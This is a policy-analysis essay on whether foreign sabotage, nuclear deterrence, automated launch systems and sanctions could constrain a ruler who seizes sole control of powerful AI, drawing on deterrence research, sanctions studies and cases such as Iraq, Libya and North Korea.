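A rival's progress in AI may also be hard to see. Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American equivalents. A government could also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a threat, and attack. A country being watched would find it hard to tell whether spies were monitoring its project or stealing from it.

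Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which at least adds warnings and inspections. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a government that has publicly committed itself to sabotage may find it harder to wait for better information. Abecassis adds that the argument for inspections is circular, because a state can threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line only if it can already detect the crossing, and it needs inspections to do that.

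Sabotage may delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Chips spread among many owners and sites would be harder to reach than centrifuges in one plant. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but never stopped them. The Gulf strikes fit this pattern, since most of Amazon's customers moved elsewhere.

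Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might press on despite sabotage, but they argue that sabotage would slow it and force it to spend money on protection, and that its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that developers could easily hide from physical attack, because frontier data centres are so large and produce so much heat that they would be difficult to put underground. Protecting them would also take time that a developer in a race can't spare.

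A delay may not be enough to deter anyone, however. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Let V be the value a government puts on dominance, C the cost of the project, and p the chance that the project survives sabotage. The government should go ahead if pV is greater than C. If V is 100 and C is 5, a 5 per cent chance of success is enough. If the saboteurs also threaten to inflict further damage D when the project fails, the condition becomes

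p > (C + D) ÷ (V + D)

With D at 50, the government needs a 37 per cent chance. The extra threat therefore deters far better, but carrying it out would mean attacking targets other than the AI project, which could start a general war. Abecassis makes the same point, arguing that MAIM is safest when it threatens only the project but is then probably too weak to deter.

If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. Under MAIM, states are therefore meant to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making the AI industry so resilient that an enemy would gain little by attacking it. This may be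 better for peace between great powers, but data centres built to survive foreign attack would also survive it if a dictator controlled them.

### A ruler who threatens only the country's own people

MAIM depends on foreign governments fearing for their own survival. A dictator who uses drones to police a country of ten million people does not threaten their survival, and the record of intervention suggests that sympathy for the victims would seldom be enough to make them intervene. The warning sign they watch for, AI that does its own research, could also be absent, because a regime does not need such AI to watch streets and break up crowds. It could use models it had bought or downloaded, and foreign governments would see no dangerous project under way.

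Another difficulty is that MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, while a coup may take days. Afterwards, saboteurs would face a working system with copies of its software in many places, and would have to keep damaging it for as long as the regime repaired it. The argument that data centres can't be built underground also weakens, because it concerns the enormous sites that train frontier models. Running an existing model for police work could take far less equipment, and a ruler who was not racing anyone could take the time to bury it.

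The situation is different in a country at the frontier of AI. If one person took sole control of America's best AI, the Chinese government could not tell whether that person wanted to rule only the United States or the whole world. It would have the same reasons to prepare sabotage either way, and Americans might benefit from a threat China made to protect itself.

The regime's subjects might also be worse off under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A rival state would have to keep its AI development below a threshold and accept inspection, and a sole ruler could agree to both while keeping complete control at home. Foreign governments that had secured their own safety would then have a reason to leave the regime alone, and perhaps even to prefer it to an unpredictable successor.

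### How a leading state could reassure the others

Such a bargain works only if foreigners believe the ruler. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI allowed it to. The paper calls such a threat "trampling". The aim is to keep rivals from starting a war out of fear. The paper is about the American government in general, but the difficulties it identifies would be greater under a sole ruler.

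One method is costly signalling, which means accepting a disadvantage that an aggressive state would not accept. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. First, the balance of power will have changed by the time the promise matters. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage might no longer care about its reputation, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait, and then break its word. Second, the government may change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

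The other method is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes trampling very difficult or impossible afterwards. It doesn't depend on anyone's continuing goodwill but is technically much harder. The nearer-term steps they consider include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and changing who in government may use the most powerful systems and who may authorise war.

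Reassurance doesn't have to be complete, because rivals will be unsure of several things at once. Suppose they see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use the advantage against them. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance that all three happen. If credible restraint halves the chance of use, the overall risk falls to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look riskier. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rivals catch up.

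A sole ruler would have fewer ways to reassure rivals. Voters, legislators and officials who can resist an order make a government's promises more believable, although Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A ruler who had removed these checks could change policy overnight. Rivals might at least deal with the same person for decades instead of a new president every few years, but any promise would depend on that person's mood and eventual successor.

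The remaining option is the foreclosure guarantee, in which a ruler could let foreign inspectors into the data centres or give other governments a way to shut down the systems that threatened them. But the same AI might run both the air force and the police, so the ruler would have to be sure that foreigners who could shut down the air force's systems couldn't also shut down those of the police.

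## Would nuclear weapons protect a sole ruler from outside pressure?

A ruler who refused to let foreign inspectors examine the regime's AI could try to deter foreign governments instead. Nuclear weapons deter invasion well, but they are much less useful against sanctions, export bans, sabotage or a revolt at home.

### How a small arsenal can stop a large army

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation. A government that could win a war stays out of it because the loser could still destroy some of its cities. For that threat to hold, enough of the loser's weapons must be able to survive a surprise attack. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the American technology and national security specialists Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described how nuclear powers maintain it. The United States divides its weapons among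 underground silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also use trucks to move missiles between hiding places.

An attacker has to destroy every weapon, which gets harder as the arsenal grows. If the attacker destroys each of n weapons with probability k, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one survives = 1 − kⁿ

| Weapons in the arsenal | Attacker destroys each with 95% probability | 99% | 99.9% |
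|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

If a government thinks that losing one city would be 100 times as bad as removing the ruler would be good, it should hold back whenever the chance of losing a city is above 1 per cent. Even against an attack that destroys 999 in every 1,000 weapons, the chance that at least one survives is just under 1 per cent for an arsenal of ten and nearly 6 per cent for an arsenal of 60. But these figures overstate the ruler's protection, because one bomb could destroy every weapon in a shared depot, and a surviving missile may break down or be too slow to get past the enemy's defences.

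### What the weapons don't prevent

Winter-Levy says that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take the greater risk. A ruler facing invasion has little left to lose, so a threat to use nuclear weapons is believable, but hardly anyone would believe that the ruler would start a nuclear war, and probably die in it, over a blocked shipment of drone motors.

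Nuclear powers have often been attacked. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia, some on targets connected to its nuclear forces, Iranian missiles fired at Israel, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Ukrainian troops also held part of Russia's Kursk region for months. But none of these attacks came close to overthrowing a nuclear-armed government, and an attack that did would have carried a far higher risk of a nuclear response.

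Nuclear weapons do little to protect rulers from their own people, because a ruler cannot sensibly bomb the capital to stay in power. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with the largest arsenal in the world, and Pakistan's army overthrew its prime minister in 1999, a year after the country's first nuclear tests.

It is less clear whether nuclear weapons would deter covert action. Way and Weeks (2012) argue in *Making it Personal* that foreigners hesitate to undermine a nuclear-armed regime because a rogue army faction or terrorists could get its weapons. This risk gives outsiders a reason to be careful about who would take over, but it would not stop them from spying or planting faulty software in the regime's drones.

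Nuclear weapons are also of little use for extracting concessions. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which uses a threat to prevent an action, from compellence, which uses one to make another government change course, for example by lifting sanctions. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They argue that compellence works best when the state making the threat could take what it wants by force, or could carry out the punishment without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear bombs are bad at conquering territory, and using one would have severe consequences for the user.

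The raw figures exaggerate how poorly nuclear states' threats work compared with those of other states. Threats from nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and threats from other states 32 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the two researchers' later book. Much of that gap comes from the years before anyone had the bomb. Since 1945, non-nuclear states have succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts, or 23 per cent, according to Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*.

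Other researchers are less dismissive of nuclear coercion. The Good Authority article uses the same data and concludes that the nuclear balance matters a great deal. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found a success rate of 30 per cent, and they expect coercion to succeed more often when the challenger can do far more nuclear damage than its opponent. A dictator with a few dozen warheads who wanted Washington to lift an embargo would be the side able to do far less damage.

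### Why personalist rulers want the bomb and struggle to build it

Personalist regimes, dictatorships in which one person rather than a party or an army controls policy and appointments, are the nearest historical equivalent to a sole ruler. They have sought nuclear weapons unusually often. Way and Weeks compared personalist regimes with all others from 1946 to 2009. For most of that period, they identified personalist regimes using eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. These regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 to 7 per cent of their years in power, against 2.1 to 2.7 per cent for other regimes, depending on which source was used to date the nuclear programmes. After controlling for military resources, income and the number of neighbouring states, the study found that personalist regimes' odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about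 five or six times as high.

Part of that difference arises because personalist regimes spend so long pursuing the bomb. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 and never got one, which adds 33 years to the total. When Way and Weeks looked only at decisions to start a programme, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely to start one in a given year. That estimate is much less certain because it rests on 15 to 17 programmes.

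Way and Weeks think personalist rulers want nuclear weapons partly because they fear capable generals. Saddam Hussein restricted communication between senior officers so tightly that Iraqi commanders could hardly plan or train together. A nuclear programme gives military power to scientists, who are less likely to attempt a coup. Personalist rulers also have fewer colleagues able to object to the expense or to the sanctions that follow. A ruler with an obedient machine army would have less reason to fear a coup, but would still want nuclear weapons if a neighbour had better machines.

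The same distrust makes the bomb harder to build. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes through archives and interviews with their scientists. She found that Iraq almost succeeded while Libya did not come close, according to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*. Rulers like Hussein and Gaddafi weakened state institutions to protect themselves, she explains in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016). This left their governments unable to plan a complicated technical project, carry it out and check the results.

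Capable AI could plan such a project and check the scientists' reports without becoming a political rival, so this weakness may matter less in future. But enriching uranium would still take large plants, which foreign governments can find and bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026 before it had a bomb. A ruler is most exposed while the programme is unfinished. Someone who seized one of the nine countries that already have nuclear weapons would avoid that stage.

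### Libya and North Korea

Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme in December 2003. In February 2011 Libyans rose against him. NATO members and their allies began bombing his forces in March, as his troops reached the rebel city of Benghazi. Rebels killed him in October. The Wilson Center notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives, and that other authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their own programmes.

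Dictators have drawn a stronger lesson from Libya than the facts support. Gaddafi gave up nuclear equipment rather than weapons, and after 33 years of trying he was still nowhere near a bomb. Having one would not have prevented the uprising, but it could well have kept NATO's aircraft away. Without them, his army might have retaken Benghazi and put down the revolt.

North Korea continued its nuclear programme and sped it up after seeing what happened to Hussein, according to Way and Weeks. Han (2026) reports in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that the country had an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and could make enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. At that rate, it would have roughly 120 to 260 by mid-2035. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic weight, yet have little ability to make it do anything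 it strongly opposes.

Nuclear weapons strengthened North Korea's position, but the country was already hard to attack. By its first nuclear test in 2006, the regime had survived for more than 50 years after the Korean War, with artillery in range of Seoul and China as an ally.

A North Korean law passed in September 2022 provides for the possibility that an enemy might kill the leader, Kim Jong Un, before he can give an order. It confirms that Kim alone decides on nuclear use, but if an attack endangers his command of the weapons, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The law is meant to convince the United States and South Korea, which have rehearsed a strike to kill Kim, that his death would not prevent a nuclear attack on them. In November 2026 North Korea published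 a revised constitution that expands Kim's authority over the nuclear forces (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

"Automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire without waiting for Kim Jong Un, not necessarily that a computer would launch the missiles. *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, Ellen Kim's analysis for CSIS, warns that passing authority down the ranks in this way could make a crisis less stable.

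### Who would launch the missiles for a regime of one?

Nuclear weapons need people to build, guard and launch them, and those people are a check on the ruler. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors. A launch officer might also refuse to avenge a dictator who is already dead, since firing would probably bring a counterattack on the officer's own family. If foreign governments expect that refusal, the threat of revenge will deter them much less.

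A ruler can prepare for an attack by delegating the decision to retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. Delegation works only if the ruler trusts the commander with the power to start a nuclear war, and a ruler who has replaced every general with a machine is unlikely to trust anyone that much.

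The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, it watched for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official on duty. Winter-Levy describes Perimeter as triggering retaliation automatically, but in Schwartz and Horowitz's account a person still had to act. A sole ruler could remove that person from the system and would then need nobody's loyalty to retaliate.

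Automating launch would also remove the chance for an officer to recognise a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every hundred years on average, and each one triggers a launch. The chance of an accidental nuclear war over a 30-year reign is then about 26 per cent. If a human officer catches nine false alarms out of ten, it falls to about 3 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show how much one sceptical person can reduce the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a hacker could try to set off an automatic system to start a war between two enemies.

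Under a sole ruler, an automatic launch system would also have to tell a foreign attack from trouble at home. If the ruler had a heart attack or rebels cut the palace's communications, a badly designed system could mistake the event for a foreign strike on the ruler and fire at a country that had done nothing. Foreign governments that knew this would have a reason to keep the ruler healthy and in power.

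Automation might also make nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened, and some respondents read that a computer would launch it automatically. Members of the public who read this were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. Members of parliament who read it were nine points more willing to back down, though on average they did not find the threat more believable. They may have been less sure what a machine would do.

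These effects are modest, and survey answers may not predict what a government would do in a crisis. Foreign governments might also suspect a bluff, though Schwartz and Horowitz think those governments would more readily believe an autocrat known to distrust the army, a description that would fit a sole ruler.

The United States and China have informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether such assurances extend to every nuclear power.

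### Could AI take the protection away?

An attacker with much better AI might escape retaliation by destroying every weapon at once, by cutting the links that carry the order to launch, or by shooting down whatever missiles remained. The idea that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy is older than the current AI boom. Nuclear states have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them, usually in concrete silos, and by hiding them. *The New Era of Counterforce*, by Lieber and Press, argues that more accurate missiles have made silos less protective and better sensors have made weapons harder to hide. It adds that accurate strikes could cause almost no radioactive fallout, which would remove one of the main reasons not to attempt them.

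Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make a disarming attack affordable by making military hardware cheap. Such an attack has always been physically possible, Pimpale says, but far too expensive. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then launch many radar satellites to spot trucks and the faint wakes of submarines, follow the submarines with underwater drones, and keep tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. A weaker country could build more missiles, but each would cost more than the leader spent to counter it.

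Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. In the illustration, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of the interceptor that stops it from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only make the two cost the same. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale expects some savings there, because a satellite part that sells for more than $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of materials. But those savings would require cheaper testing and larger production runs as well as cheaper engineers.

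Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and again in the 80,000 Hours interview, that the attacker's task would stay extremely hard. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could be disastrous. The defender can respond with cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and recordings of submarine noise. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on an AI system that had never done this before.

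AI may even help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

Missile defence does not protect an attacker from nuclear retaliation well enough to change this soon, at least between great powers, because decoys cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

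Most of the sceptics' arguments concern Russia and China, which have hundreds of missiles, several kinds of launcher and room to hide them. A dictator with 60 weapons, no quiet submarines and only a small country in which to move truck-mounted missiles could lose the ability to strike America much sooner than they would. He could still threaten his neighbours. North Korea, for example, could threaten Seoul with short-range missiles, or with a bomb in a fishing boat, long after its intercontinental missiles had become useless. Whether that would deter the United States depends on how much it cares about South Korea.

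Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least confident about the case of very fast AI progress. The danger depends on whether one country's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice a new fleet of satellites but might not notice that AI had suddenly become much better at reading images from existing ones. Until they adapted, an attacker might see an opportunity that its victim didn't know existed. Armies and governments would still need time to test the system and decide to trust it, which would provide some protection.

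A sole ruler of the leading AI power would be better placed than anyone to use such a window, with no cabinet or general to argue against the gamble, and a sole ruler of a weaker country would have to fear it. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the mere impression that a rival could find the weapons might destabilise deterrence. The easiest response is to launch sooner, on less evidence and with fewer people involved, so the rulers with the most vulnerable arsenals would have the strongest reasons to hand the launch decision to a machine.

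## What can sanctions and diplomatic isolation do when enforcers no longer need paying?

Foreign governments could still refuse to trade with a sole ruler who had nuclear weapons. Sanctions are the usual response to a dictator nobody wants to fight. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. But sanctions mostly threaten a dictator through supporters who expect rewards, and a ruler whose enforcers are machines has fewer supporters to reward.

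### How sanctions put pressure on a dictator

Dictators reward their supporters with tax breaks, scarce luxuries, better housing and higher salaries. When sanctions reduce the money for these rewards, some supporters may defect, as Devpolicy Blog's *The human rights effect of economic sanctions* (2023) explains. Business owners who lose export markets or foreign bank accounts may press the ruler to make concessions, or may look for a new ruler. Ordinary people who can't find work may blame the government and join the opposition. Sanctions can also leave the regime unable to buy weapons and spare parts.

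Sanctions can leave supporters unpaid, business owners angry and citizens poorer, but this endangers a ruler only if those people act on their discontent. Sanctions that cause a shortage of spare parts weaken the regime even if everyone stays loyal. *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* (Peez, 2026) calls the first aim coercing and the second constraining, and adds a third, signalling disapproval. Sanctions have generally done badly at coercing governments and better at constraining them, but constraint is harder to see. Russia, for example, is still fighting in Ukraine, though arguably less effectively than it would be without sanctions.

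### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate is that sanctions succeed 34 per cent of the time. It comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which examined 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Each case received two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A case could therefore count as a success even if the government only partly achieved its goal, provided the sanctions contributed substantially.

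The political scientist Robert Pape puts the figure at about one in twenty. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed an earlier edition of the study, which counted 40 successes among 115 cases, and accepted only five of the 40. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the other side demanded after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40 cases. In eight others the target had made no meaningful concession, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

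Uganda shows the difference between asking whether sanctions caused an outcome and asking whether they contributed to it. Hufbauer and Schott counted British and American sanctions against Idi Amin as a success because Amin fell and they thought the sanctions had helped. Pape attributed his fall to the Tanzanian army. In an exchange published alongside Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* in *International Security*, Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied that it had asked only whether sanctions contributed.

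Pape's standard is the right one for judging whether sanctions alone could remove a sole ruler, and they almost never could. But Pape deliberately did not ask whether economic pressure makes military force more effective, and a ruler might well face both. Counts like Pape's can also miss rulers who gave in to a threat before anyone imposed sanctions, and Peez thinks this makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

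Sanctions succeed less often when the aim is to remove a dictator. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, attempts to change a regime or make it more democratic succeeded in 31 per cent of cases overall, but in only 23 per cent where the target was an autocracy. Autocrats who give in may lose their wealth and their lives, so almost any economic loss is preferable to giving in. Relations before the dispute matter too. Attempts at regime change succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms and 15 per cent where they had been antagonists.

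### Why personalist rulers have been more vulnerable

In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power, sometimes in a coup, but had little effect on regimes run by a party or an army. They combined records of sanctions with data on authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997. Governments may prefer to sanction rulers who already look weak, which would make sanctions seem more effective than they are, so the researchers corrected for how governments choose their targets.

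Personalist rulers are more vulnerable to sanctions because they tend to depend on revenue from abroad, such as foreign aid and earnings from natural resources, to pay for patronage, the jobs and favours that keep their supporters loyal. Ruling parties and armies usually have stronger institutions, which let them raise taxes at home and move spending to repression or to the supporters who matter most. Escribà-Folch and Wright found an exception for personalist rulers who export oil, since they can usually find another buyer.

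Sanctions have brought down personalist rulers by depriving them of the money for patronage. A sole ruler would be the most extreme personalist ruler in history, but would not necessarily be vulnerable in the same way, because a ruler who had replaced most supporters with machines would need little patronage. A ruler who had only partly replaced them would still be vulnerable.

### How sanctions can make repression worse

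Sanctions can also harm the people they are meant to help. *Better or worse* (Peksen 2009) found that sanctions led to more disappearances, killings, torture and political imprisonment, even when their purpose was to improve human rights. This supports the explanation that repression increases because the ruler can protect the security forces from the losses while everyone else becomes poorer and angrier. If sanctions had mainly weakened the regime's ability to coerce, human rights should have improved.

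Extensive sanctions did more harm than selective ones, and sanctions imposed by several countries did more harm than those imposed by one. Broad, multilateral sanctions are also the most likely to cost a regime serious money. *Economic Sanctions and Political Repression* (Peksen and Drury, 2009) similarly found that political freedoms declined the longer sanctions continued. But governments often impose sanctions on rulers who are already becoming more brutal, so some of the later repression might have happened anyway.

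Liou, Murdie and Peksen (2021), in *Revisiting the Causal Links between Economic Sanctions and Human Rights Violations*, found strong evidence that sanctions provoke dissent, especially violent dissent, which governments then suppress, and that governments short of revenue repress more. They found weaker evidence that poor governments lose control of their police, who then abuse people on their own initiative. Automation would probably reduce such abuse, since a machine gains nothing from extorting money at a checkpoint. But it would make deliberate repression cheaper, so a ruler might hesitate even less to suppress unrest.

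Iran shows how sanctions can anger a population without removing its government. *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* (2026) cites estimates that by 2019 the Iranian middle class was 28 per cent smaller than in a statistical model of Iran without sanctions. It also cites estimates that an unexpected tightening of sanctions raised the risk of civil disorder and terrorism but lowered the risk of escalation to civil war. The uprising of January 2026, which the regime survived, fits this pattern.

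### Iraq under embargo, 1990 to 2003

Few countries have faced harsher sanctions than Iraq under Saddam Hussein. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with the country. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that economists tended to think the cost would make Hussein withdraw within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. Nobody found out who was right, because an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait early in 1991. Iraqis in the south and north then rose against Hussein, and the Republican Guard crushed them. The embargo stayed in place, mainly to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

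The embargo cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national output, yet Hussein kept power for more than 12 years after it began. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues count as successes, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its output, excluding Iraq, whose losses would have distorted the average.

He did it by protecting his supporters and making other Iraqis bear the loss. The Republican Guard and Hussein's kinsmen, who formed his winning coalition, continued to receive their rewards. Most other Iraqis came to depend on government food rations, which made them poorer and easier to control. From 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and the regime took kickbacks on the contracts and smuggled more oil through neighbouring countries. American investigators later estimated its illicit income over the whole period at nearly $11 billion. Pape had described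 this as a common pattern, in which even unpopular rulers protect their supporters by shifting the burden to people with no political power.

The embargo was much better at limiting what Hussein could buy. Iraq never rebuilt the army it had in 1990, and American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion of 2003. Baghdad fell within three weeks. Weapons inspections, American air patrols and Hussein's distrust of his own generals also contributed. Still, the embargo helped keep Iraq weak enough for a foreign army to defeat quickly, although it had failed to turn Hussein's supporters against him.

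The suffering of Iraqi civilians eventually made the embargo hard to defend abroad. A survey in 1999 suggested that child mortality had doubled. Later surveys found no such rise, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Hussein's government had manipulated the figures. By then governments had largely abandoned complete trade bans. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, such bans affected 3 per cent of country pairs in the early 1990s but have affected less than a tenth of 1 per cent since 2003. Most sanctions now restrict finance, travel or arms instead of trade. A future sole ruler would therefore be unlikely to face sanctions as severe as Hussein did.

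### A budget without enforcers

A simple budget shows what changes when machines replace people. Suppose a dictatorship has revenue of 100. It spends 60 on its supporters, including the pay of soldiers and police, and 20 on equipment, which leaves 20 for everything else. Sanctions then cut its revenue to 60. Even if the ruler cuts everything else, supporters and equipment still cost 80, so the regime is 20 short and some soldiers, police or senior officials will go unpaid.

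An automated regime might need 10 for its few remaining supporters, such as engineers, and 35 for equipment, a total of 45. The same sanctions would then leave it with 15 to spare. During the transition, while the ruler is buying machines but still paying the people they will replace, the regime would need 95.

| | Human enforcers | During the changeover | Automated force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on supporters | 60 | 60 | 10 |
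| Spending on equipment | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Total needed | 80 | 95 | 45 |
| Balance when revenue falls to 60 | −20 | −35 | +15 |
| Largest cut in revenue the regime can absorb | 20% | 5% | 55% |

If these figures are roughly right, sanctions would be most dangerous to a ruler while machines are replacing human enforcers, when even a small loss of revenue would force a choice between funding the machines and paying the people. Foreign governments would then do best to impose severe sanctions early. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend this for sanctions in general, because a target under slowly increasing pressure has time to find other suppliers. But early sanctions could backfire, because wages are the largest item in the budget and a ruler short of money would have a strong reason to finish replacing the people who receive them.

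The automated regime in the table has enough money overall, but it may not have enough foreign currency. Soldiers accept local currency, which a government can print. Foreign companies that sell motors, sensors or chips usually want dollars, euros or yuan, which a country has to earn, borrow or take from its reserves. Suppose exports brought in 50 of the original 100 and sanctions reduced that to 10. The human regime imports 5 of its 20 in equipment, so 10 in foreign currency is more than enough. The automated regime imports 25 of its 35 and can pay for only 40 per cent of those imports.

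Sanctions that limit the supply of new machines would shrink the force gradually. If a regime has 1,000 machines and a fifth wear out each year, it needs 200 new ones a year to keep the force at full size. If sanctions limit it to 80, the force shrinks to 880 after one year, 597 after five and 464 after ten. Stockpiles and parts from broken machines would slow the decline, and a domestic parts industry would prevent it.

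Sanctions on an automated regime should therefore target supplies more than wages, as export controls on chips already do. Pape calls a ban on specific critical goods a strategic embargo and doesn't count it as a success or failure, because it isn't meant to change anyone's mind. The low success rate he reports for sanctions is therefore little evidence of how well such an embargo would work. Hufbauer and colleagues do count attempts to weaken an enemy's military potential, and find that 9 out of 29 succeeded, but those cases include the two world wars, in which armies did much of the weakening.

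The small amount left for supporters also matters because it pays the engineers the machines depend on. A ruler with 15 to spare could double their pay, but money is worth less in a country whose shops sell no foreign goods. Foreign governments might achieve more by offering engineers visas and jobs than by freezing their bank accounts.

### What isolation costs a ruler

Foreign governments can also refuse to treat a ruler as legitimate. They can withhold recognition, exclude the regime from international bodies, freeze its assets, ban its officials from travelling, and indict the ruler for crimes. Part of the purpose is to embarrass the ruler in front of supporters and the public. A ruler with automated force would have little reason to care what either group thought, so the practical effects would matter more than the embarrassment.

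Diplomatic recognition can be worth a great deal of money. In January 2019 the United States recognised Juan Guaidó, the leader of Venezuela's legislature, as the country's interim president, and more than 50 other governments eventually did the same. Nicolás Maduro kept control of the army, the police and the presidential palace, but because Britain had recognised Guaidó, English courts would not let Maduro's officials withdraw Venezuelan gold worth more than a billion dollars from the Bank of England. Losing access to gold or currency reserves would hurt a ruler who needs to buy machines abroad far more than the insult of losing recognition.

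Frozen reserves are the largest sums at stake. In 2025 the European Union immobilised €210 billion of Russian state assets indefinitely, according to the Kyiv School of Economics. Other rulers have presumably learned from this, and someone planning to seize complete power could first move the country's reserves into gold at home or into banks in friendly countries. Exclusion from international bodies hurts a ruler less. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, the country's ambassador to the UN denounced the junta and kept his seat, but the junta continued to buy drones from China.

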